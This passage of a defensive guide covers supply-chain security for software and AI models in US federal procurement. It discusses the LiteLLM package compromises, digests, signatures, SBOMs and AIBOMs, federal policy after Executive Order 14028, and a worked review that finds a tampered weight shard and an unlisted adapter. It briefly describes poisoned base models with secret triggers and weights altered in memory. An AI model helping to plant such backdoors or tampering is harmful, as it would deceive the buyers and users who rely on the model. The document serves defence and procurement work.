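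PyPI compared these downloads with LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million a week and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations had fetched the newest version. A lock file with hashes would have kept those installations on an earlier version. `pip freeze` doesn't produce such a file, because it records names and versions without hashes. After the attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 checksums for the releases LiteLLM had audited, so users could check the copies they already had.

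A lock file helps only if the team created it before the attack. Anyone who created a new one during those two and a half hours could have recorded the malicious package's hash as the correct value, and every later check would have passed.

Signed records could have helped in the March attack on LiteLLM if they had already been in use. LiteLLM later adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for releasing packages from an approved pipeline without a long-lived token. Releases made this way can include an attestation, here a signed record of the workflow that published the file. A release uploaded with a stolen token would lack the usual record, and users who required one could reject it.

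This protection did not help with the October release, because the attacker had gained control of the pipeline. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, someone used the key to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

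The attacker changed the release system to fetch the package from a malicious repository, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the result. A customer who checked the signature would have found the expected signer. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys. That change protects against key theft, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the key because the pipeline did the signing.

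A provenance record might have revealed the attack. If it had named the malicious repository as the source, customers who accepted releases only from the usual repository could have blocked the release. But the attacker controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories and could have put the malicious code in the usual one.

Better access control could have stopped the attack at more points. Revoking the master key at any time between May and October would have blocked this route. LiteLLM also normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed the rule that week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the rule would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch it off.

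PyPI froze the October release after about an hour and 45 minutes, and LiteLLM removed the container images about an hour later. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

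Teams can avoid most releases of this kind by waiting. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than, say, three days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks by a wide margin. It would also delay an urgent fix for a vulnerability like the ones Cohen and Shriki found, so teams need a way to let security updates through. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, do this by default. A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the malware before it ends, which becomes less likely if every cautious user waits.

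After either attack, an SBOM would have helped customers find the malicious version in their products. Anyone who had installed that version needed to update the package and replace every password and key it could have read. But an SBOM for the finished product would not list copies on developers' laptops or in build pipelines, where the March malware could steal credentials as soon as someone installed it.

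### Changes after loading, and models the customer never sees

Once the classifier is running, the service uses the copy of the weights in memory. An attacker who can run code inside the service can change that copy, and the files on disk will still match their digests. The SBOM and the signature wouldn't reveal the change either. A malicious Python package could make such a change because it runs in the same process as the model.

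The team can make the weights in memory harder to alter by isolating the service from other programs, limiting its permissions and blocking network connections it doesn't need. It can also hash those weights at intervals and compare the results with tensor digests from an approved copy. Nathanson and colleagues include tensor checksums in their framework to detect such changes, but they haven't yet shown that the method works over time on live systems. An attacker who controls the process could alter the check itself or restore the original weights before each one. Restarting the service from verified files removes the altered weights, but a malicious package would load again with the service.

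With a hosted model, the customer has no files to hash, and the provider could change the model without changing its name. A signature would help only if the provider signed a statement of which model produced each answer and the customer had reason to believe that statement.

For hosted models, the customer can run the same documents through the model at regular intervals and compare the labels. A sudden increase in wrong labels would be a reason to contact the provider. A few changed labels prove little, because many language models give slightly different answers to the same input. A routine test is also unlikely to include an attacker's secret trigger. The customer can also ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. These terms give the customer grounds for complaint if the provider breaks them, but no way to detect the breach.

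### Attack, control and result

In this table, a digest check counts as detecting an attack only if the reference digest predates the attack and comes from a source the attacker couldn't alter. A signature check counts only if the customer knows which signer to expect.

| Attack | SBOM or AIBOM | Digest | Signature | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or base model | Names the data or model, if known | Misses it | Misses it | Behavioural tests; access control for the data |
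| Harmful code in a file before hashing | Shows the file type at most | Misses it | Misses it | Safe formats; file scanning |
| Lookalike publisher | Shows the wrong name, if someone reads it | Misses it | Detects it if the real publisher signs | A list of approved publishers |
| Re-registered publisher name | Misses it if it records only the name | Detects it, except on a first download | Detects it if the original publisher signed | A pinned commit; an internal copy |
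| File changed in storage or transit, or a swapped mirror | Supplies reference digests if it arrives separately | Detects it | Detects it | Read-only storage |
| Silent update under the same name | Lists the old version | Detects it | Misses it if the publisher signed the update | A pinned commit |
| Listed package with a newly reported vulnerability | Finds affected products | Misses it | Misses it | Prompt updates; configuration checks |
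| Malicious package uploaded with a stolen token | Finds it after a report | Detects it with an older lock file | Detects it if users require the pipeline's signed record | A cooldown; short-lived tokens |
| Malicious package from the official pipeline | Finds it after a report | Detects it with an older lock file | Misses it | A cooldown; access control for the pipeline |
| File signed with a stolen key | Supplies reference digests if it arrives separately | Detects it | Misses it | Revoking the key |
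| Weights altered in memory | Misses it | Misses it if the check covers only files | Misses it | Isolation; checks of the weights in memory |
| Change to a hosted model | Lists the service but not its files | Customer can't compute one | Usually unavailable | Regular tests; contract terms |

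## Find out what federal rules require after Executive Order 14028

Since January 2026, each US agency has set its own requirements, so an agency buying the document classifier could ask for an SBOM, digests of the weights, both or neither. No government-wide rule appears to require suppliers to provide either one. Executive Order 14028 did not directly order suppliers to provide SBOMs, and the White House has since withdrawn the memoranda that gave the section containing its SBOM clause most of its practical force.

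### What section 4 of the order directed

President Biden signed the order on 12 May 2021. Section 4, whose text appears in the Federal Register (2021), deals with the software supply chain. In it, Biden told NIST to issue guidance on ten subjects, including these four:

- using automated tools or similar processes to protect the integrity of source code
- keeping accurate, current data on the origin of code and components
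- giving a purchaser an SBOM for each product, either directly or on a public website
- ensuring and attesting to the integrity and provenance of open-source software in a product, as far as practicable

The list also includes attesting to secure development practices, which later took up most of the government's attention.

Section 4 does not mention models, weights or training data. An agency could reasonably treat the classifier's base model as a component and ask where it came from. The wording gives less support for requesting digests of the four shards, because the integrity clauses cover source code and open-source software, and the classifier's weights are neither.

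Section 4 of Executive Order 14028 lists SBOMs only as a topic for guidance. It also called for the 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM, but it does not require software companies to provide one.

### How a duty on agencies reaches a supplier

Biden set up two ways for the guidance to affect suppliers. One was through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. OMB had 30 days after NIST issued the guidance to take steps to make agencies follow it when they bought software. Agencies could ask for more time or, in exceptional circumstances, a waiver.

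The other route was the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The Department of Homeland Security would recommend contract language, and the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, would amend it as appropriate. Agencies would then remove products that did not meet the new rules from the large standing contracts they use for purchasing.

An OMB memorandum binds agencies, so the classifier's supplier breaks no rule by ignoring it, although it may lose the sale because the agency can't use its product. If the requirement is in a contract clause, the agency can enforce it against the supplier.

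Only the OMB route produced results. In 2022, OMB expected the FAR Council to propose a rule on a standard attestation form, but in January 2025 President Biden was still ordering officials to draft the contract language.

### The attestation form, 2022 to 2025

NIST's guidance included the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), its catalogue of secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), known as M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producer could attest to following NIST's practices. This attestation was a compliance form in which a supplier described its own conduct, not a signed in-toto record.

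M-22-18 covered new software, including cloud services, and older software after a major version change, such as from 2.5 to 3.0. A supplier that couldn't attest to a practice had to explain what it did instead and write a plan to adopt the practice. The agency could still use the software if it found the explanation and plan satisfactory. For critical products, the agency could require an independent assessment.

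Even OMB's strictest rules did not make SBOMs compulsory. An agency could ask for one when inviting bids if the software was critical or if the agency saw another reason. "Critical" software includes programs that need elevated privileges or direct access to networks and computing resources, so a document sorter might not have qualified. The agency could still have asked for the sorter's SBOM or for other evidence, such as the results of integrity checks on the source code.

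OMB gave agencies 270 days to collect attestation forms for critical software and a year for everything else. According to NIST, OMB's companion memorandum, M-23-16, addressed the timelines, clarified the scope and explained how to handle suppliers that planned to attest but couldn't yet. CISA published the form.

In Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Biden sought evidence to back up suppliers' security attestations. He wrote that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". He ordered new FAR language that would require suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestation forms, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check that every form was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the test results,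 naming the supplier and software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The National Law Review noted that CISA would have had to invest resources in the programme.

The plan lasted less than five months, until President Trump removed it on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He kept the instruction to update the SSDF, with a preliminary version due by 1 December 2025, but dropped the steps that would have written the update into OMB's requirements. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors* (2025) quotes the administration's explanation that departments and agencies were better placed to make such technical decisions.

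M-22-18 remained in effect after these amendments, so agencies still had to collect the forms, but nobody was required any longer to turn the requirement into a standard contract clause. A LexBlog summary described the attestation requirement as "in limbo".

### What OMB changed in January 2026

The Office of Management and Budget ended the uncertainty on 23 January 2026, when its director, Russell Vought, rescinded both earlier memoranda and replaced them with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), which is barely two pages long.

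| Subject | Under M-22-18 | Under M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's attestation form | Agencies had to collect it | Agencies may use it |
| SBOM | Agencies could require one | Agencies may require a current one on request |
| Inventory | Agencies had to list their software | Agencies must list their software and hardware |
| Cloud services | The same rules as for other software | An SBOM term should cover the running production environment |
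| Security requirements | NIST's guidance, for every agency | Each agency's own policy, based on its risks and mission |

The rules changed less for SBOMs than for attestation forms. Agencies could choose whether to ask for an SBOM before January 2026, and they still can. They no longer have a common procedure for that choice, which included an instruction to consider accepting SBOMs that other agencies already held. There is now a suggested contract term under which a supplier provides a current SBOM whenever the agency asks.

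The cloud provision, which is in a footnote, could create a lot of work for the classifier's supplier. If the supplier hosts the classifier as a service, an agency that follows the footnote will ask for an SBOM of the live servers. A scan of the container image wouldn't be enough, so the supplier would have to generate the SBOM from production and regenerate it for each request if anything had changed.

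OMB also refers agencies to the SSDF and to CISA's 2025 draft of the minimum elements. CISA and its partners published the final version six months after the memorandum, so a contract that copies OMB's reference would cite an outdated draft. The agency and the supplier should state in the contract which edition applies.

A supplier that agreed in 2024 to provide an SBOM or an attestation form still has to provide it until the agency changes the contract, because rescinding a memorandum doesn't change existing contracts.

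### Which parts of section 4 remain in force

Executive Order 14028 is still in force. Trump's order of June 2025 amended two other executive orders but not this one. Vought didn't mention it in his memorandum M-26-05, which couldn't have repealed a presidential order anyway. A lawyer who needs certainty about section 4 should also read Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes the order's purpose as speeding up cyber defence that uses AI.

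Although the text of section 4 survives, much of it has little practical effect:

| Part of section 4 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on secure development, 4(e) | Agencies may use it |
| Minimum elements for an SBOM, 4(f) | The 2026 list replaced the 2021 one; a supplier has to follow it only if a contract requires this |
| OMB to make agencies follow NIST's guidance, 4(k) | The instruction stands, but OMB has withdrawn the memoranda that carried it out |
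| Contract language through the FAR, 4(n) to 4(p) | The instruction stands, but Trump cancelled the 2025 plan to act on it |

The situation in the third row is legally awkward. Biden told OMB to "take appropriate steps to require" that agencies comply, but OMB no longer requires it. OMB could reply that "appropriate" lets it choose the steps, though it is hard to see how an optional form requires anything. Outsiders probably can't compel OMB to require compliance, because executive orders usually include a clause denying anyone a right to enforce them, as Executive Order 14306 does.

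M-26-05 now sets the inventory requirement. It applies to agencies, not suppliers, and an agency could meet it by listing the products it uses, without knowing which packages or models are inside each one. An agency that bought the classifier could record only "document-sorting service, version 1.5.0".

### Was the old process a burden?

In M-26-05, Vought called the earlier requirements "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said they kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware. He gave no figures for the cost of the process and no evidence about its effect on security.

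Steve Lipner of the industry group SAFECode disagreed about the burden, writing in the group's response to the memorandum that SAFECode "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". He argued that a supplier only had to state that it followed the selected practices, which any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly be following already. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered only part of the SSDF.

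Lipner's account is probably accurate for large software companies. A start-up with six engineers and no written development process would have found it harder to sign the form honestly, though arguably an agency should want to know that before buying.

The stronger part of Vought's criticism is the word "unproven". A company's own assurance on a form is weak evidence, as Biden acknowledged in Executive Order 14144. Biden wanted CISA to check the forms against evidence, while Trump's officials stopped requiring them. The checking never began, so nobody knows how many of the forms would have passed.

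Lipner's strongest argument is for consistency. Under the old rules, a supplier could prepare one attestation for the whole government, and an agency with few software experts could rely on a common baseline. If each agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers will have to analyse each set and prepare separate documents for it, which leaves less time for securing the software. He urged agencies to base their requests on the SSDF. Vought would presumably answer that a weapons laboratory and a parks service face different risks. Both points can be right, since agencies could share a format for evidence but require different amounts of it.

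### Measures that could require an AIBOM

Agency rules had already begun to diverge. According to AFCEA's *Enhancing the Army's Digital Defenses*, the Army has its own SBOM policy for software providers. M-26-05 rescinds only OMB's memoranda, so it doesn't cancel that policy. Several newer measures deal specifically with AI, but none yet requires suppliers in general to provide an AIBOM.

Representative Bynum of Oregon made the most explicit proposal in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would have added a requirement for an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" to the annual defence bill. The Pentagon could not have signed, renewed or extended a contract for goods or services that use AI until the supplier submitted one. The supplier would also have had to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

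For each model, Bynum asked for the name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence and an "integrity reference". She asked for much the same for each dataset, plus its country of origin. She didn't define "integrity reference", but a SHA-256 digest of each shard, or of a manifest, would be the obvious choice. The classifier's CycloneDX file already has many of these entries for the model. It would need many more to cover the rest of her list, which includes the graphics processors, the system's accounts and permissions, and a history of who changed which component and why.

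The House probably never voted on the proposal. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments in largely alphabetical order and has no entry for Bynum between Burlison and Calvert. The House passed the bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, when the bill was not yet law. Negotiators can add provisions that never had a floor vote, so Pentagon suppliers should check the final act for bill-of-materials terms.

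The previous year's defence act is already law, and it deals with model weights directly. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says that section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering source code, weights, training data and the software behind them. The framework must address risks including data poisoning and tampering. The Pentagon must then add it to its own supplement to the FAR, which would bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, but Congress set no deadline for this step. The firm notes that the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors began with a similar provision in the 2020 act and was not finalised until autumn 2025.

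*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a new instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September and binds the military services and other parts of the Pentagon. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. They must file it with their other evidence about the software, in a role the instruction describes as "analogous to the SBOM".

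That wording covers the tools that help make a program. If a coding assistant wrote part of the document-sorting application, the record would list the assistant. It wouldn't necessarily describe the model that sorts the documents, which is the main subject of an AIBOM. The instruction also has procedures on software component transparency and build provenance, so a Pentagon buyer may well ask for an SBOM too. The supplier's obligation would come from its contract.

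The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs standing contracts that many agencies buy through, may introduce a common AI clause for civilian agencies. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) describes a 6 March draft that would make contractors disclose every AI system they use in performing a contract. GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones.

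GSA has since revised the draft, which remains a proposal. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports two new exceptions, one for language models inside common commercial products such as word processors and one for models that are "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. The document classifier probably fits neither, because the whole purpose of the service is to sort documents with a language model. Disclosing which model the service uses would still provide much less information than an AIBOM.

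### The European Union's fixed date

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs a legal duty instead of leaving them to agency discretion. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU must draw one up, whether or not a customer asks for it. The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA and its partners now recommend. Manufacturers don't have to publish it or give it to customers, but national authorities can demand to see it. A supplier that sells the classifier in both markets may therefore have to keep an SBOM for European regulators, while a US agency can get one only by writing the request into its contract.

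## Match the evidence to a federal buyer's request

A contract that requires only "an SBOM" doesn't specify which release the SBOM must describe or whether it must cover the weights. CISA and its partners advise organisations to address their SBOM practices explicitly in any contract. The SSDF helps because it gives the supplier and the agency a numbered list of practices to cite.

### The SSDF tasks that this evidence supports

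Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, divide secure development into about 40 tasks, each with a code. The SBOM, manifest, signature, provenance record and verification log bear mainly on five of them. (A verification log is a dated record of each check, the files it covered and the result.)

Task PS.2.1 is to give customers the information they need to check a release. The classifier's manifest and signature do this.

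Task PS.3.1 is to archive each release with its integrity and provenance data. Souppaya and colleagues suggest read-only access to the archive, and either signing the supporting data or storing it separately from the release files. For the classifier, this means keeping all 14 GB of every release, because a digest can't recreate a lost shard. Task PS.3.2 is to maintain and share provenance data for every component, for example in an SBOM.

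The last two tasks deal with third-party components. Under PW.4.1, the supplier finds out where a component came from and assesses its risks before using it. Under PW.4.4, it keeps checking whether the component meets the supplier's requirements, including whether anyone still maintains it. For the base model, the evidence would be a log of the digest check at download, the scan results and the name of the person who approved the model.

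PW.4.1 suggests building a program from verified source code if the supplier can't confirm the origin of the compiled version. The classifier's team can't do the equivalent for its base model because it has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training.

NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, warns against treating the framework as a checklist. The statement "complies with the SSDF" therefore gives a reviewer very little information. A request should name the tasks and the evidence the agency expects for each.

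### What NIST adds for weights and training data

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) extends the SSDF to AI models. It covers fine-tuning models and building them into other software, so both the base model's developer and the classifier's supplier can use it.

Under PS.2.1, NIST recommends providing "cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" for a model and its components, and signatures for changes to the model. A supplier could provide only hashes for the model itself, so an agency that also wants a signature should ask for both. PS.1.3, a new task, covers protecting the weights and configuration from unauthorised access and modification. Under PW.4.4, the supplier should verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model it acquires, along with datasets, configuration parameters and "adaptation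 layers", which would include adapters.

The recommendations on training data are weaker. NIST says developers should check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, track its provenance when known, and document which data has no known provenance. But it asks them only to *consider* disclosing the provenance to others, so a developer could follow every recommendation and still tell the classifier's team nothing about the base model's training data.

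The document does not cover deployment or operation, so an agency that wants its servers to check the weights each time the service starts has to write that requirement itself.

SP 800-218A is still current, although in January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted it. The Office of Management and Budget points agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices". It is unclear whether that phrase covers SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication, so a contract should cite it by name.

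NIST published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST still listed version 1.1 as final when it updated the project page in April. The draft keeps the tasks for release integrity and archiving almost the same as in version 1.1 and adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates. However, it has no appendix linking the tasks to Executive Order 14028, so a contract that relies on those links should cite version 1.1.

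### From the order's clauses to the evidence

The table is based on that appendix, where Souppaya and colleagues list the tasks that can help with each clause of section 4(e). It includes only the tasks most relevant to the classifier and adds the evidence its supplier could send.

| Clause of section 4(e) | SSDF tasks | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i), (ii) Secure development environments, and artifacts that demonstrate them | PO.3.3, PO.5.1, PO.5.2 | None of the five | How securely the developer works |
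| (iii) Integrity of the code | PS.2.1, PS.3.1, PW.4.4 | Manifest, signature, verification log | That nobody altered the files before signing |
| (iv) Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | PW.4.4, RV.1.1 | SBOM, for the agency's own lookup | That the supplier looked for flaws and fixed them |
| (v) Artifacts from the checks in (iii) and (iv) | PO.3.3, PW.8.2 | Verification log | That the checks were thorough |
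| (vi) Provenance of components, and controls on them | PS.3.1, PS.3.2, PW.4.1, PW.4.4 | SBOM, provenance record | That the record is true and the controls work |
| (vii) An SBOM for each product | PS.3.2 | Signed SBOM | That the SBOM is complete |
| (viii) A vulnerability disclosure programme | RV.1.3 | None of the five | That the supplier acts on reports |
| (ix) Attestation to secure practices | All that suit the risk | None of the five; the supplier signs a compliance form | That the form is true |
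| (x) Integrity and provenance of open-source software | PW.4.1, PW.4.4, PS.2.1, PS.3.1, PS.3.2 | SBOM with package hashes, verification log | That the open-source code is safe |

A supplier could send all five kinds of evidence even if its engineers shared one administrator password. To learn how the developer works, the agency needs other evidence, such as a compliance form, a penetration-test report or an outside assessment.

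In *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022), NIST advises agencies to request high-level artifacts and accept a supplier's own attestation unless the risk calls for someone else's. For higher-risk purchases, it suggests reviewing lower-level artifacts and asking for more detailed SBOMs, with a vulnerability report for each component. An agency might accept the supplier's attestation and high-level artifacts for a service that sorts catering invoices, but it should request more evidence for one that sorts asylum applications.

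### A purchase with two faults

Suppose an agency buys version 1.5.0 of the document-sorting service to run on its own servers. The contract requires a current SBOM on request, a SHA-256 digest of every model file, and signatures on both the SBOM and the model. When the agency makes its request, the supplier sends:

- the CycloneDX SBOM and its signature
- the model's signature file, which contains the manifest
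- a signed provenance record that names the base model's commit, the training code and the digest of the labelled documents
- the verification log from the release pipeline
- a note that explains every field marked unknown or withheld

The supplier should first install the release on a clean machine and run the agency's checks itself. This catches ordinary mistakes, such as an SBOM left over from version 1.4.0.

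The agency's reviewer first checks the signatures against the root certificate that the supplier provided when they signed the contract. The SBOM's signature is valid, the SBOM describes version 1.5.0, and its shard digests match those in the signed manifest. The reviewer then runs the model verification command on the files installed on the server. The manifest's signature is valid, but the command fails because the files don't match the manifest's list.

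To find out why, the reviewer hashes each file and compares the results with the manifest and the SBOM:

| File on the agency's server | In the SBOM | In the signed manifest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards 1, 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Matches |
| Shard 3 | Yes | Yes | **Does not match** |
| Index, configuration and tokenizer files | Yes | Yes | Matches |
| `adapter_model.safetensors` and its configuration file | **No** | **No** | Nothing to compare |

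The reviewer also compares the SBOM with the Python packages in the container and finds no differences. CISA and its partners suggest binary analysis tools as another way to detect unlisted components. The reviewer doesn't start the service, because one of its shards has already failed.

Shard 3's hash doesn't match, but its size is right, and the index and the other shards match. This rules out an interrupted download or a re-sharded model. The mismatch could still come from a harmless edit to the file's header or from tampering. The reviewer rejects the file, keeps a copy for investigation and asks the supplier for shard 3 from its release archive.

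The archived shard matches the manifest, so the supplier's release was sound and the agency's copy changed between the archive and the server. The agency has to find out who could write to the file along the way. If the archived copy had also failed to match, the reviewer would have rejected the whole release, because the supplier could no longer produce the files it had signed.

The signing tool lists every file in the model's directory, so an adapter missing from that list was probably added after the supplier signed the release. The adapter may also be active, because Transformers can load one automatically if the companion library for adapters is installed and the model's folder contains the adapter's configuration file. In that case, the three intact shards would not show that the model runs as the supplier released it.

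The supplier says that a support engineer added the adapter during installation to improve results on the agency's forms. Even if this is true, a revised SBOM listing the adapter wouldn't be enough, because the agency would still have no signature covering it and no record of the data used to train it.

The supplier can either remove the adapter and reinstall version 1.5.0 from the archive, or issue version 1.5.1 with a new SBOM, manifest, signature and provenance record that cover the adapter. If the agency ran its accuracy tests with the adapter in place, the results don't apply to version 1.5.0 without it.

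The reviewer rejects the release and records the two faults, the digests, and the supplier's answers in the agency's verification log. After the supplier reinstalls the service, the reviewer repeats every check on every file, because whoever changed shard 3 may have had access to the others. If everything matches, the agency accepts the release and stores the release's approved digest for the start-up check.

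### When the supplier can't provide everything

Buyers sometimes request information that the supplier doesn't have or can't share. The supplier should provide everything it can support and mark the rest as unknown or withheld. The sample clauses below are starting points for an agency's lawyers, who should also set the time limits.

If the service sends each document to another company's model through an API, the supplier can state the provider, the model's name and version, the address it calls and the data it sends. It has to mark the hash of the weights as unknown, not withheld, even if the provider is keeping the hash secret, because the supplier never had the files.

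Nathanson and colleagues found that questionnaires work better with separate questions for a model's developer and the organisation that deploys it. Here, the supplier can answer questions about its connection to the model, but only the provider can answer questions about the weights. The agency has no contract with the provider, so the supplier has to obtain those answers. NIST suggests an agreement that assigns each practice to a party and specifies how that party will attest to it. For example:

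> The Contractor shall identify the provider and version of every externally hosted model. It shall give the Agency 30 days' notice before changing either. It shall obtain the provider's written statement of how it protects the model's weights, or inform the Agency that the provider has refused.

If a base model's training data is unknown, the supplier can still state the model's name, commit, licence and digests, and describe its own scans and tests. It should mark the training data as unknown rather than guess at a plausible description such as "public web text". This is consistent with NIST's advice to document which data has no known provenance.

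Nathanson and colleagues recommend accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and suggest recording the source of each answer and how confident the supplier is in it. This is more useful than "unknown" alone because it shows that the supplier looked for the information. The supplier can put the longer answer in a CycloneDX property.

If the agency can't accept undisclosed training data, it should say so when it invites bids. After the award, the supplier can't produce information that the base model's developer has never released, and replacing the base model would mean fine-tuning and testing the classifier again. An agency that can accept the gap might write:

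> The Contractor shall list all training data of unknown provenance, including data used by third parties, and shall update the list within 10 days of learning more. It shall test the model for the behaviours listed in Annex A before delivery.

**A service updated every day.** If the supplier hosts the service and releases a new version daily, an SBOM can be out of date before anyone reads it. The supplier's pipeline can generate an SBOM for each release and publish it at an address that includes the version number. The agency can then fetch the SBOMs it needs instead of receiving hundreds a year.

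The contract has to define the "current" SBOM, which is difficult when updates are released in stages and can be reversed, as Booth and colleagues recommend. During a staged release, two versions run at once, and either may process the agency's documents. After a reversal, the earlier version's SBOM is current again. The supplier therefore needs both the SBOMs and a record of which version served the agency at what time.

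Daily code fixes also differ from changes to the model. NIST recommends retesting a model when its developer retrains it or adds new sources of data, and an agency may want to run its own tests before it relies on new weights. The contract can treat the two separately:

> A "current" SBOM describes every version serving the Agency at the time of its request. The Contractor shall keep each SBOM, and a record of when each version was in use, for three years. The Contractor shall give 14 days' notice before changing any model weights, adapter or tokenizer.

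A supplier may be unable or unwilling to disclose model weights because a licence forbids it or because the weights are its main trade secret. Keeping them private can also be good security. NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access to them.

The supplier can still provide the digests, because nobody can reconstruct a 3.5 GB shard from its 64-character digest. If a supposedly proprietary model is an unmodified copy of a public one, someone may be able to discover this by comparing its digests with those of the public files. A buyer would want to know that, so the risk of exposure isn't a good reason to mark the digests as withheld. The supplier may have better reasons to withhold details of the architecture or the training data.

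The agency can't recompute the digests without the files. It has to trust the supplier or send someone to check:

> The Contractor shall provide a signed SHA-256 digest of every model file. For each new model release, it shall allow an assessor chosen by the Agency to recompute the digests on the production system, without copying the weights.

The assessor should choose the hashing program and watch it read the files the service loads. Otherwise, the supplier could present a clean copy of the model from another folder.
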